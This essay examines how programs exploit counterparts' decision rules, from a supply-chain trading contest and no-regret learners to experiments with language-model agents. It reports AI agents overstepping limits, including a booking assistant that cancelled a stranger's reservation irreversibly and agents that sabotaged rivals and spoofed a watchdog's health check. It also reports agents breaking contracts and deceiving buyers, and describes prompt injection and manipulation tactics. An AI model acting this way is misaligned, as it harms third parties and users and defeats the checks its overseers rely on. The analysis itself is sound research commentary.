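Blocking also served the blocker's interest. When the researchers let programs choose among all three strategies, each program blocked with probability 0.58 in equilibrium.

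### How the organisers changed the rules

For 2004 the organisers introduced storage costs and a new pricing formula. *Designing and Evaluating an Adaptive Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management Applications*, by He, Rogers and colleagues, explains that the price now rose with the quantity requested. Deep Maize's trick no longer worked, because the partial offers it had relied on became very expensive.

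The organisers multiplied storage costs by five after the qualifying round, but the rush to order on day 0 continued. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman) reports that orders from day-0 requests rose by 14% from 2003 to 2004 in games without blocking. The same researchers spent six months simulating 2,670 games to test whether a different storage cost would have prevented the rush. Higher costs reduced early buying, but even at 320% of a part's value per year, programs would still have ordered about a third of suppliers' capacity on day 0, and almost all of them would have been losing money. *Empirical mechanism design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) concluded that no reasonable storage cost was likely to have solved the problem.

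Suppliers still reserved capacity for offers that nobody had accepted, and FreeAgent, which won the 2004 final, exploited this in a new way. It bought processors on day 0 like everyone else, since they make up about half the cost of a PC's parts. For the other parts, it sent huge requests that it did not intend to follow through on, then bought what it needed later at higher prices. Three rivals reordered the next day, when most of the capacity was free again. Deep Maize had no plan to reorder and lost an average of $5.12 million per game. SouthamptonSCM did reorder, but it got badly mismatched parts and ended its games with an average of more than 57,000 unsold components.

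This time the blocking seems to have hurt the market as a whole. *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues, measured the value created by the programs' trades as a share of what a planner with perfect information could have achieved. That share fell from 73.1% in the 2004 semifinals to 54.3% in the final, a drop the paper attributes to FreeAgent. Deep Maize had blocked every kind of part, whereas FreeAgent left rivals with plenty of processors but too few of the parts to go with them. This difference may explain why Deep Maize's blocking raised the field's profits while FreeAgent's wasted so much of the market's potential value.

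The 2005 rules dealt with the reservations more directly. Suppliers now held back about half of their future capacity for later business, so one request could not reserve all of it. They also compared how much each program requested with how much it bought. If a program bought too small a share, suppliers charged it higher prices and considered its requests later. Efficiency in the final rose to 87.7%, though the organisers had also increased suppliers' normal capacity by 10%, which made shortages less common.

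Early orders remained somewhat larger than later ones, but programs could now evaluate them like other purchases. *TacTex-05* (Pardoe and Stone, 2006) reports that the 2005 winner compared the prices it expected on the first two days and waited if the second day's was less than 3% higher. Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010), in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*, judge that the redesign removed the tricks that could undermine the contest. Some manipulation persisted in the market for finished PCs, where programs could see only the highest and lowest recent prices. A seller could therefore mislead rivals about what customers were paying by making a few very cheap offers.

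### Waiting for a program to concede

The suppliers in the contest did not haggle. Many negotiating programs do, and a common rule is to lower the asking price as a deadline approaches. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) set out the standard formulas in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. For a seller that starts at 10 and will accept 4 in the tenth and last round, one version gives the asking price in round t as

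price = 10 − 6 × (t/10)^e.

The exponent e controls when the price falls. With e = 1, it falls by 0.60 every round. A larger exponent delays most of the concession until the end, and an exponent below 1 makes it come earlier.

| Round | Early conceder (e = 0.2) | Linear conceder (e = 1) | Late conceder (e = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.21 | 9.40 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 7.00 | 9.81 |
| 8 | 4.26 | 5.20 | 8.03 |
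| 9 | 4.13 | 4.60 | 6.46 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If a buyer values the goods at 8 and accepts the linear seller's first price below that, it pays 7.60 in round 4 and gains 0.40. If it waits until round 9, it pays 4.60 and gains 3.40. The seller lowers its price after each round without a deal, on the assumption that the price is too high for the buyer. A buyer that can afford 7.60 but keeps refusing gets the same reductions.

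A seller that concedes late does better than a linear one against a buyer that has to settle by round 9, getting 6.46 instead of 4.60. It also hides its limit for longer. A buyer that knows the deadline and the formula can work out from a linear seller's first two prices, 10 and 9.40, that it will end at 4, but the late conceder's first two prices both round to 10.00. Conceding late doesn't protect the seller from a buyer that knows there will be a tenth round, because that buyer can wait for the price to drop by 2.46 in that round.

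Waiting is less attractive if the deal might fall through. With a 20% chance of that in every round, the buyer does best to accept the linear seller's price of 5.20 in round 8. Against the late conceder, it should still wait until round 10, because the expected gain from the final price drop outweighs the risk. A seller can protect itself by keeping its real limit above 4, or by making concessions only in return for the buyer's. Faratin and colleagues include such imitative tactics. However, two programs that each wait for the other to concede first may never reach a deal.

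Contests between negotiating programs offer some evidence that holding out can work well. In the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, pairs of programs had three minutes to agree on several issues without knowing each other's preferences. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) analysed the results in *Evaluating Practical Negotiating Agents*. The winner, HardHeaded, conceded very little until near the deadline. The runner-up, Gahboninho, made small early concessions to test how its opponent responded. If the opponent seemed likely to concede, Gahboninho conceded almost nothing more until the last few seconds.

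The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of patience, since the programs also differed in how they modelled opponents and chose offers. A hard bargainer does well when others concede, but two hard bargainers can easily run out of time before reaching a deal. Programs built on language models bargain in ordinary text and need not follow a concession curve.

### Exploiting programs that learn

A program that learns from its results can abandon a choice that keeps losing money, which should make it harder to exploit than one that follows a fixed curve. But a learning algorithm is also a rule, which a counterpart can plan around if it knows the algorithm.

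Many such algorithms are designed to have *no regret*. Regret is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the single best option throughout. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks towards zero as play continues. Some of the most common no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*: they almost always choose options whose total past payoff is close to the highest so far. They give old results the same weight as new ones.

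Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how to play against such programs in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. The game below is adapted from one of their examples. An exploiter picks a row and a learner picks a column. Each cell gives the exploiter's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

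The exploiter does best when it plays Down and the learner chooses Right. It can't get this outcome by announcing a fixed strategy, because a learner that expects Down will choose Middle. To make Right at least as good as Middle for the learner, the exploiter has to play Up at least half the time, and then its own average payoff is zero or less. The most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance is its *Stackelberg value*, which is 0 for the exploiter here.

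Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column with the best total so far, roughly as mean-based algorithms do.

1. The exploiter plays Up for 500 rounds. Left builds up a total of 50 for the learner, Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. The learner plays Left, and the exploiter earns nothing.
2. The exploiter switches to Down. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to 0 and the learner moves to Right.
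3. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but it needs 500 rounds to recover from −500. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the exploiter earns 2 in each.

The exploiter ends up with 900, or 0.9 per round. The learner ends up with 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing Middle or always playing Right. By its own measure it has no regret, although playing Middle instead of Right in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450.

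*Swap regret* measures this kind of loss as the amount the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one option with another. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an exploiter can earn no more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two options. Under mild assumptions, an exploiter can secure at least about its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. These results assume that the exploiter knows the learner's payoffs and that the game lasts long enough for the averages to settle.

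*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) considers a seller that offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. If the buyer's bidding program is mean-based, the seller can design an auction that captures almost all the value of the trade. For example, if the buyer's values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the best fixed price is $0.50, which sells half the time and earns $0.25 per round. The items are worth an average of $0.50 per round to the buyer, so the exploiting seller can earn almost twice as much as it would with the fixed price and leave the buyer with almost nothing.

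In this auction, the seller makes high bids profitable early on and expensive later, much as the exploiter in the game above switched from Up to Down. This works only if the buyer sometimes bids more than the item is worth to it. In auction formats where overbidding never helps, the seller earns the most by charging winners their own bids and lowering the minimum bid over time. That can still earn far more than a fixed price, but it may leave much of the value with the buyer. Braverman and colleagues also constructed a learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better than post the best fixed price every round.

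### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon profited from rivals' pricing rules. Many online shops use software that tracks Amazon's prices and matches them. In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon over several practices, including a pricing program called Project Nessie. The complaint says that Nessie identified products for which other shops were likely to follow a price increase, and that Amazon then raised its price and kept it high if the others followed. The FTC says that Nessie took more than $1 billion from shoppers. It also says that Amazon switched Nessie off during periods of heavy public attention, such as its Prime Day sales, and later turned it on again.

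If the allegation is correct, Amazon sent no false information, because the rivals' programs responded to a real price. A shop that matches Amazon may assume that the price reflects costs or competition, but Nessie would have raised prices because the other programs were going to copy the increases. This resembles the Stackelberg problem above, in which one player chooses first and plans for the other's response. The rivals might also have gained, much as the other computer makers did when Deep Maize blocked their orders, while customers paid more.

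Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterised Nessie, which it says was meant to stop its own price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. According to Amazon, the tool ran on a subset of products for a few years, did not work as intended, and was scrapped. In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but allowed the FTC's case to continue, including the part about Nessie. The court set the trial for February 2027, so the allegation remains unproven.

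## What changes when the counterpart is a language model?

The suppliers in the trading contest used a published formula, so the teams could find its weaknesses by reading the rules. A language model instead develops regular ways of responding that nobody wrote down, when its developers train it on a huge amount of text and then reward it for answers that score well. These habits work as decision rules. A model that usually accepts the first reasonable offer acts much like a program with that instruction in its code, but even its developers may not know about the habit until someone runs an experiment.

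Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had language models haggle over an item that cost the seller between 20 and 40 and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. As sellers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to open at round numbers such as 50, largely regardless of their cost. When each model played against a copy of itself, the opening price was also a good predictor of the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini (a value of 1 would mean that higher opening prices always led to higher final prices).

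Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a negotiator adjusts from the first number offered. A seller could exploit an anchored buyer by opening with a higher price. But the correlation may overstate the effect, because the researchers rescaled both prices using the same two valuations, which can by itself make them correlate. Assigning the opening prices at random would be a better test.

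Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their code branches the same name. An exploiter that finds a weakness in one company's shopping agent can therefore expect to find it in other agents built on that model, unless their instructions or circumstances are very different.

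### Accepting the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others sold on behalf of Mexican restaurants or contractors. The customers and businesses were invented, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The shopping agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

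The researchers scored each purchase as the value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, or at zero if the purchase lacked anything the customer had asked for. If a meal's average price was $11 and the agent paid $10, the customer would gain $12 if everything matched, but would lose $10 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they had asked for.

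The better models could judge offers well. Given the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score. But every model strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of the search results hardly affected the strongest models, so a business gained much more from sending its proposal early than from appearing at the top of the list.

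Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The ratio compares how often agents chose early and late proposals, not how much quality an agent would give up for a faster reply. Taking the first proposal harms the customer when a better one is still coming, but not when all the proposals are equally good.

Accepting the first suitable proposal is a decision rule that saves time and messages, and it makes sense if waiting is unlikely to bring a better offer. A business can exploit the rule by instantly sending a mediocre offer before its competitors can answer. This uses only permitted moves, since the offer is real and the business has said nothing false.

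The habit may also explain why more choice made the agents do worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that an agent with a longer list starts more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receives poor proposals early and accepts one of them, but they did not test this separately.

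Some businesses in the experiment tried to win customers by lying in their descriptions. They claimed fake awards, invented reviews, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, which means planting text that looks like an instruction in material that a model will read. Prompt injection often redirected all the payments of GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every form of manipulation, but it was one of the two models that in some cases always took the first proposal, so a business could still win it over by being fast.

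The participants in these markets did not learn from experience. Real businesses would probably notice that quick replies win orders, and developers could respond by making their agents collect several proposals before choosing.

### Strange arguments for a low price

In a 2026 follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft searched for weaknesses automatically. They reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. The two have five turns to agree, and any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off than no deal.

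1. The researchers gave a language model one of 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked it to turn the contents into negotiating tactics, about 12 per article. This produced some 30,000 strategies.
2. They gave each strategy to a buyer agent running on GPT-5, as instructions for how to behave.
3. The buyer negotiated with a seller agent, and the researchers counted how often the seller accepted less than $4 a bean.

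An article about activation functions, which are mathematical components of neural networks, led to a buyer that said its payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3. An article on Aboriginal Australians, which mentions rising seas at the end of the last ice age, led to a buyer that said the seller was stranded and offered it $5 for its beans as a "rescue boat".

Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, those on GPT-5 in 0.5%, and those on the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. These exploit rates count only sales below the seller's own valuation, so they would leave out a seller that could have got $7 but let the buyer talk it down to $4.10. They are also averages over the whole pool of strategies. If one strategy in 200 always worked on GPT-5 and the rest never did, the average would be 0.5%, but a buyer that had found the right strategy could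 use it every time.

Huang and colleagues hypothesise that the strategies worked because they were unlike the tricks that developers train and test models against. Developers use tricks that people would think of, so models learn to recognise familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Faced with a bizarre argument, a model trained to be helpful would engage with it instead of dismissing it.

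The results support only part of this. When GPT-5 bought from GPT-5 for 1,000 rounds without any strategies, no seller made a loss. If the true loss rate had been 0.5%, as it was with the strategies, the chance of no losses in 1,000 independent rounds would have been about 0.7%. So the strategies almost certainly made a difference. But this compares strange strategies with no strategy, and many of the strategies also told the buyer to insist on a very low price. An ordinary buyer that insisted on $3 might have caused some losses too. The researchers say that sellers resisted conventional tactics, but they give no loss rate for them. A fair test would compare buyers that demand the same price using either a plain refusal to pay more, a conventional tactic, or a strange one.

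There is also no result for Qwen3-4B without the strategies, so some of its 17.1% may be ordinary mistakes. Language models do make such mistakes in normal haggling. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), some models acting as sellers went below the wholesale cost of their goods, although they had been told never to.

Strange tactics are also hard to separate from familiar ones. One of the whimsical strategies invents a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2, which is an appeal to authority. The researchers also cite a Wall Street Journal experiment in which reporters got free snacks and other bargains from an AI that ran a vending machine, partly by showing it forged official documents, which is an old trick.

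Most of the buyers' claims would not justify selling at a loss even if they were true. If the buyer really cannot pay more than $3, or a treaty really caps the price at $2, the seller should keep its beans, which are worth $4 each to it. A seller that accepts has both believed a lie and lost track of its own limit. A few lines of ordinary code would prevent this by rejecting any sale below $4. The exception is a claim that changes what the beans are worth, such as that a climate crisis is about to make them worthless. A seller that believes this would be right to take $2, so protecting it depends on checking the claim.

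### Trusting a source that lies

Anthropic tested how well its models check claims. In each run, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not see. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

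The agent could catch the liar because the scouts' reports partly overlapped. If one scout says a road is fast and two others say it is slow, the first is probably wrong, and an agent that remembers this can discount that scout's later reports. Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports and never learned, and the other ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it.

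As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in four scenarios. The weaker models assumed the scout was trustworthy and failed to revise that assumption when the evidence contradicted it.

A real adversary would be harder to catch than this scout. It could tell the truth until a decision was important enough to lie about, or lie only about things no other source could see. Contradictions would then appear too late or not at all. The scores measure how well models detect a careless liar, and a real adversary would probably do more damage.

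Making an agent more suspicious in general also makes it less likely to believe agents that are telling the truth. In a second experiment, Anthropic divided facts among four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. To succeed, agents had to mention what only they knew, and the others had to believe them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

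An agent that distrusted every unusual report would resist the lying scout but would also ignore the one colleague with the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can get better at resisting lies without getting worse at accepting unusual reports that are true. Anthropic points out that besides their own judgement, people have reputations, courts and colleagues with long memories, most of which AI agents lack.

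### Sellers that exploit a reputation system

Reputation protects buyers only if bad ratings hurt the seller. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, and ran it five times for ten rounds each.

A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. The seller chose which to make and how to advertise it, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. Selling a high-quality product honestly therefore earned the seller $4, while selling a low-quality product advertised as high-quality earned $6. The cheated buyer lost $4, because it had paid $8 for a product it valued at $4. Buyers then rated the seller with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

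During the game, the researchers interviewed the sellers about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. Each question offered two answers, one of which exploited the weakness. The sellers did not remember the interviews.

| Weakness | The exploiting answer | Share of sellers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The last round has no future | Switch to low quality | 100% |
| Sellers can start again under a new identity | Do so to erase bad ratings | 63.4% |
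| New sellers have no history | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43.4% |
| Cheap sales can build a reputation | Cut prices to gain ratings quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | Be dishonest until they appear | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit reputation systems without instruction. The agents' answers are weak evidence for this, because the questions described each weakness and suggested how to use it. In a hypothetical question about the last round, the researchers asked whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize" its final profit, the goal they had given it. When they asked about new identities, they told sellers that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, whether or not it had. They also asked about cutting prices, which sellers could not do because the market fixed all prices.

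The sellers' behavior is more informative. In the market with ratings alone, an average of 45.8 of the 357 sales in each run (about 13%) were deceptive. The paper reports a higher figure, 26.2% of listed products, alongside the interview results. The sellers also took new identities about 10.6 times per run, so they used at least one of the weaknesses.

But cheating was much more profitable than these rates suggest. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so no seller lost business because of bad ratings. With its budget of $18 a round, a seller could make nine low-quality products, advertise them as high-quality and earn $54. The same budget paid for only four high-quality products, which earned $16 if sold honestly. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale from the first round. The GPT-4o sellers were told to maximise profit but sold most of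 their products honestly.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a *warrant*, a stake that the seller loses if a buyer challenges the claim and it is false. The stake was $8 for a product advertised as high-quality, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. A seller that cheated earned $6 but lost the $8 stake if challenged. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns whenever p is above 1/4.

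With warrants available, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. The sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total benefit rose from $776 to $1,485, mainly because more of the trade was in genuine high-quality products. The stake made a false claim expensive immediately, so the effect did not depend on future sales. But warrants were optional, and since everything sold, a purely profit-seeking seller would have left them off its false claims and kept the full $6. The warrants worked so well partly because the GPT-4o sellers did not do this.

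The researchers also posted messages to the sellers about financial pressure. With warrants, there was almost no deception when the messages concerned higher platform fees or an urgent debt. When the messages described a price war, there were 8.0 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, not a clear difference over five runs.

Since GPT-4o played every part, the results may reflect one ageing model's habits more than the behavior of language models in general. Stronger models could be more honest sellers or less honest ones, because they might better understand both the value of honesty and the profit from cheating.

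### Breaking a contract with a cooperative partner

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. In its main game, a customer orders meals from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in some weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in others. Ingredient prices can change, and food can spoil or get lost. Nothing enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot talk after signing it.

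To study how models keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and had each model carry them out with a simple program as its partner. One of these programs, the *conditional complier*, kept its side of the contract until it detected a breach by the model. Its decision rule includes a trust assumption, that a partner with a clean record so far will keep performing.

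The models often took advantage of this. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 41.7% of its games as the supplier, GPT-5.6-Sol in 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1%. The conditional complier did so in only 2.8% of games when it played the supplier. As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to hold back.

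Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more as suppliers by breaking contracts. They earned 53.9 and 54.7, compared with 49.0 for the conditional complier, but would have earned only 41.1 and 44.9 without their gains from periods in which they broke the contract. They broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95% as when it was 55%, so difficulty alone does not explain their behavior.

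Some of the violations may still have been mistakes. In what they call a preliminary analysis, the researchers used a language model to help analyse the agents' written reasoning, and judged 93.6% of the customers' violations deliberate but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. A supplier may misjudge how many ingredients it needs, whereas a customer only has to choose whether to pay. In one deliberate case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments would no longer cover its costs, then stopped.

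The models themselves were much harder to exploit. When a program broke the contract from the start, they broke it in return in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, though some took longer than others. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped delivering, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing. Claude Opus 5 was also the supplier most likely to cheat a cooperative partner.

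The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own results. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut violations to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. It also cut their earnings, and suppliers earned much less than the conditional complier. So the models' behaviour depends heavily on what their users ask for, and a user who wants profit has a reason not to ask for restraint.

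When the models negotiated their own contracts, 15.1% of the agreements left a party worse off than it would have been without a deal. The models faced uncertainty about prices, spoilage and deliveries, but no strange arguments. A program that followed a simple concession formula found better contracts than the language models, and its advantage grew as uncertainty increased.

### Do ruthless agents do better?

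Several experiments suggest that stronger models get better deals at the expense of weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both sides were given the retail price. The buyer was also given a budget, and the seller an estimated wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the worst. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 also got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

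The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

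One of the researchers, Jiaxin Pei, told Stanford HAI that stronger agents "can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". Getting a better deal need not involve a false trigger, since a strong model may simply bargain better against everyone. Weaker agents also caused some of their own losses. In one example, a buyer with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for a $1,000 iPhone.

Zhu and colleagues did find one buyer habit that a seller could exploit. Buyers with large budgets settled too early and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A seller that could guess the budget could use it to decide when to stop conceding.

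A model's bargaining skill can also depend on its role. Ríos and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer. They also found that GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-4.1 mini, although the two have similar scores on general tests, so someone choosing an agent could not rely on those scores to tell whether it would lose money to another model.

A competition at MIT seems to point the other way. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions, not the strength of the model. The agents haggled over a chair and negotiated a lease and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

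The researchers used another language model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which is why they earned more in the lease and job negotiations. When they did reach a deal, however, they got less out of it than colder agents, whereas dominant agents got more.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they would accept, then answered any offer worse than that by asking how it was supposed to agree to it. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and included safeguards to stop opponents from reading its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

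The ruthless agent lost the competition because the scoring counted its opponents' satisfaction. It would have won if the scoring had counted only the value it claimed. The main argument for warmth is therefore the extra deals it brings, which are worth most when both sides can gain from trading concessions. In a negotiation over a single price, every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

Even there, pushing too hard can backfire. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale of any seller but closed so few deals that it earned less in total than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1. In both studies, tough bargaining got more from each deal but lost some deals altogether. The MIT competition never pitted a strong model against a weak one, so the studies' findings on whether strong agents take advantage of weak ones conflict less than they appear to.

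The MIT agents also met each opponent only briefly and carried no memory from one negotiation to the next. An opponent that had revealed its secrets could not refuse to deal with the same agent again or warn others about it, so only the judges' scoring penalized the ruthless agent for its methods.

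## How do agents exploit the defaults, time limits and trust of tools, graders and online services?

Most of the software an agent uses is designed for cooperative users, unlike negotiation programs, which are designed to deal with a party that wants something different. A booking site acts on a cancellation because customers normally cancel only their own bookings, and a test script relies on the computer's clock because programs normally don't change it. An agent that gets stuck on a task can come across such assumptions without looking for them.

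### A booking site with a missing check

In August 2026 news organisations reported that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other software. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, a man's AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking site that let it book classes months beyond the site's normal time limit. The man, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked it to move him up. The assistant discovered that the site let any user cancel any other user's reservation. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the assistant as saying it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The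 test removed a stranger from the list and moved the man up to third. When he asked the assistant to undo this, it said it could not add the person back.

The trigger here was a cancellation request, and the intended condition was that the holder of the place wanted to give it up. On many sites, a cancellation request almost always means that the holder wants to give up the place, because each customer's page shows only that customer's bookings. But an agent can send requests directly to the server, including ones the page has no button for, so the server has to check each request itself.

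The agent apparently forged nothing and the site accepted its request, so the trick is closest to the route of permitted moves, although the gym would probably not have approved it. The agent also described the cancellation as a test, but a security tester would normally have used a second account of their own so that nobody lost a place.

The day after the story broke, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published a statement linking the incident to specification gaming (ASD, 2026). That description fits if the man wanted other customers left alone, as his attempt to reverse the cancellation suggests. ASD advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially when they affect other people. Because the cancellation was irreversible, approval would have helped here only if the agent had asked before the test.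 ASD also advises organisations to scan their software for such flaws, because agents may find them quickly and at scale.

The public account comes mainly from the user and the agent's messages. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had answered Engadget's request for comment.

### Three agents rewriting one server

Opus 4.6 also took part in an experiment that Anthropic based on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite an application's server-side Python code in a different language. They worked in separate virtual machines on one shared server, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

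Only one version could serve the application at a time, so each agent kept finding that something had undone its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised code as another agent's.

One disguise exploited a trust assumption directly. The agent responsible for the TypeScript version had a *watchdog*, a script that keeps checking which program is running and acts if it finds the wrong one. The watchdog relied on a health check, a short status report that a program returns on request. Opus 4.6, working on the Rust version, wrote down a plan:

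1. Build the Rust program.
2. Make its health check report the name "typescript".
3. The watchdog then takes the Rust program for its own and leaves it running.

The watchdog was meant to check that the TypeScript program was running, but it relied on the name in the report. Anthropic doesn't say whether the disguise worked. A self-reported name is adequate for catching crashes and mix-ups, but not a program that a rival has written to report a false name. Comparing the running file with the agent's own copy would have been a stronger check, but at least some agents had full administrator rights on the server and could have tampered with that too. Separate permissions would have protected the TypeScript agent better than an improved watchdog.

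Anthropic classified an episode as ending by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all agreed to a resolution. Some episodes never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

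The truce figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some of its episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access. Anthropic concludes that skill at a task and willingness to cooperate are separate traits, and that a more capable model can take forceful action sooner. All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so the results don't show how a model inclined to make peace would do against one that kept fighting.

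Agents that reached a truce often left messages apologising for their sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Several Mythos 5 groups instead held a contest over which language gave the fastest application. In one case, the Rust agent proposed an objective, measurable test that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. Because the Rust agent had helped to choose the rule, it did not need to trigger it falsely.

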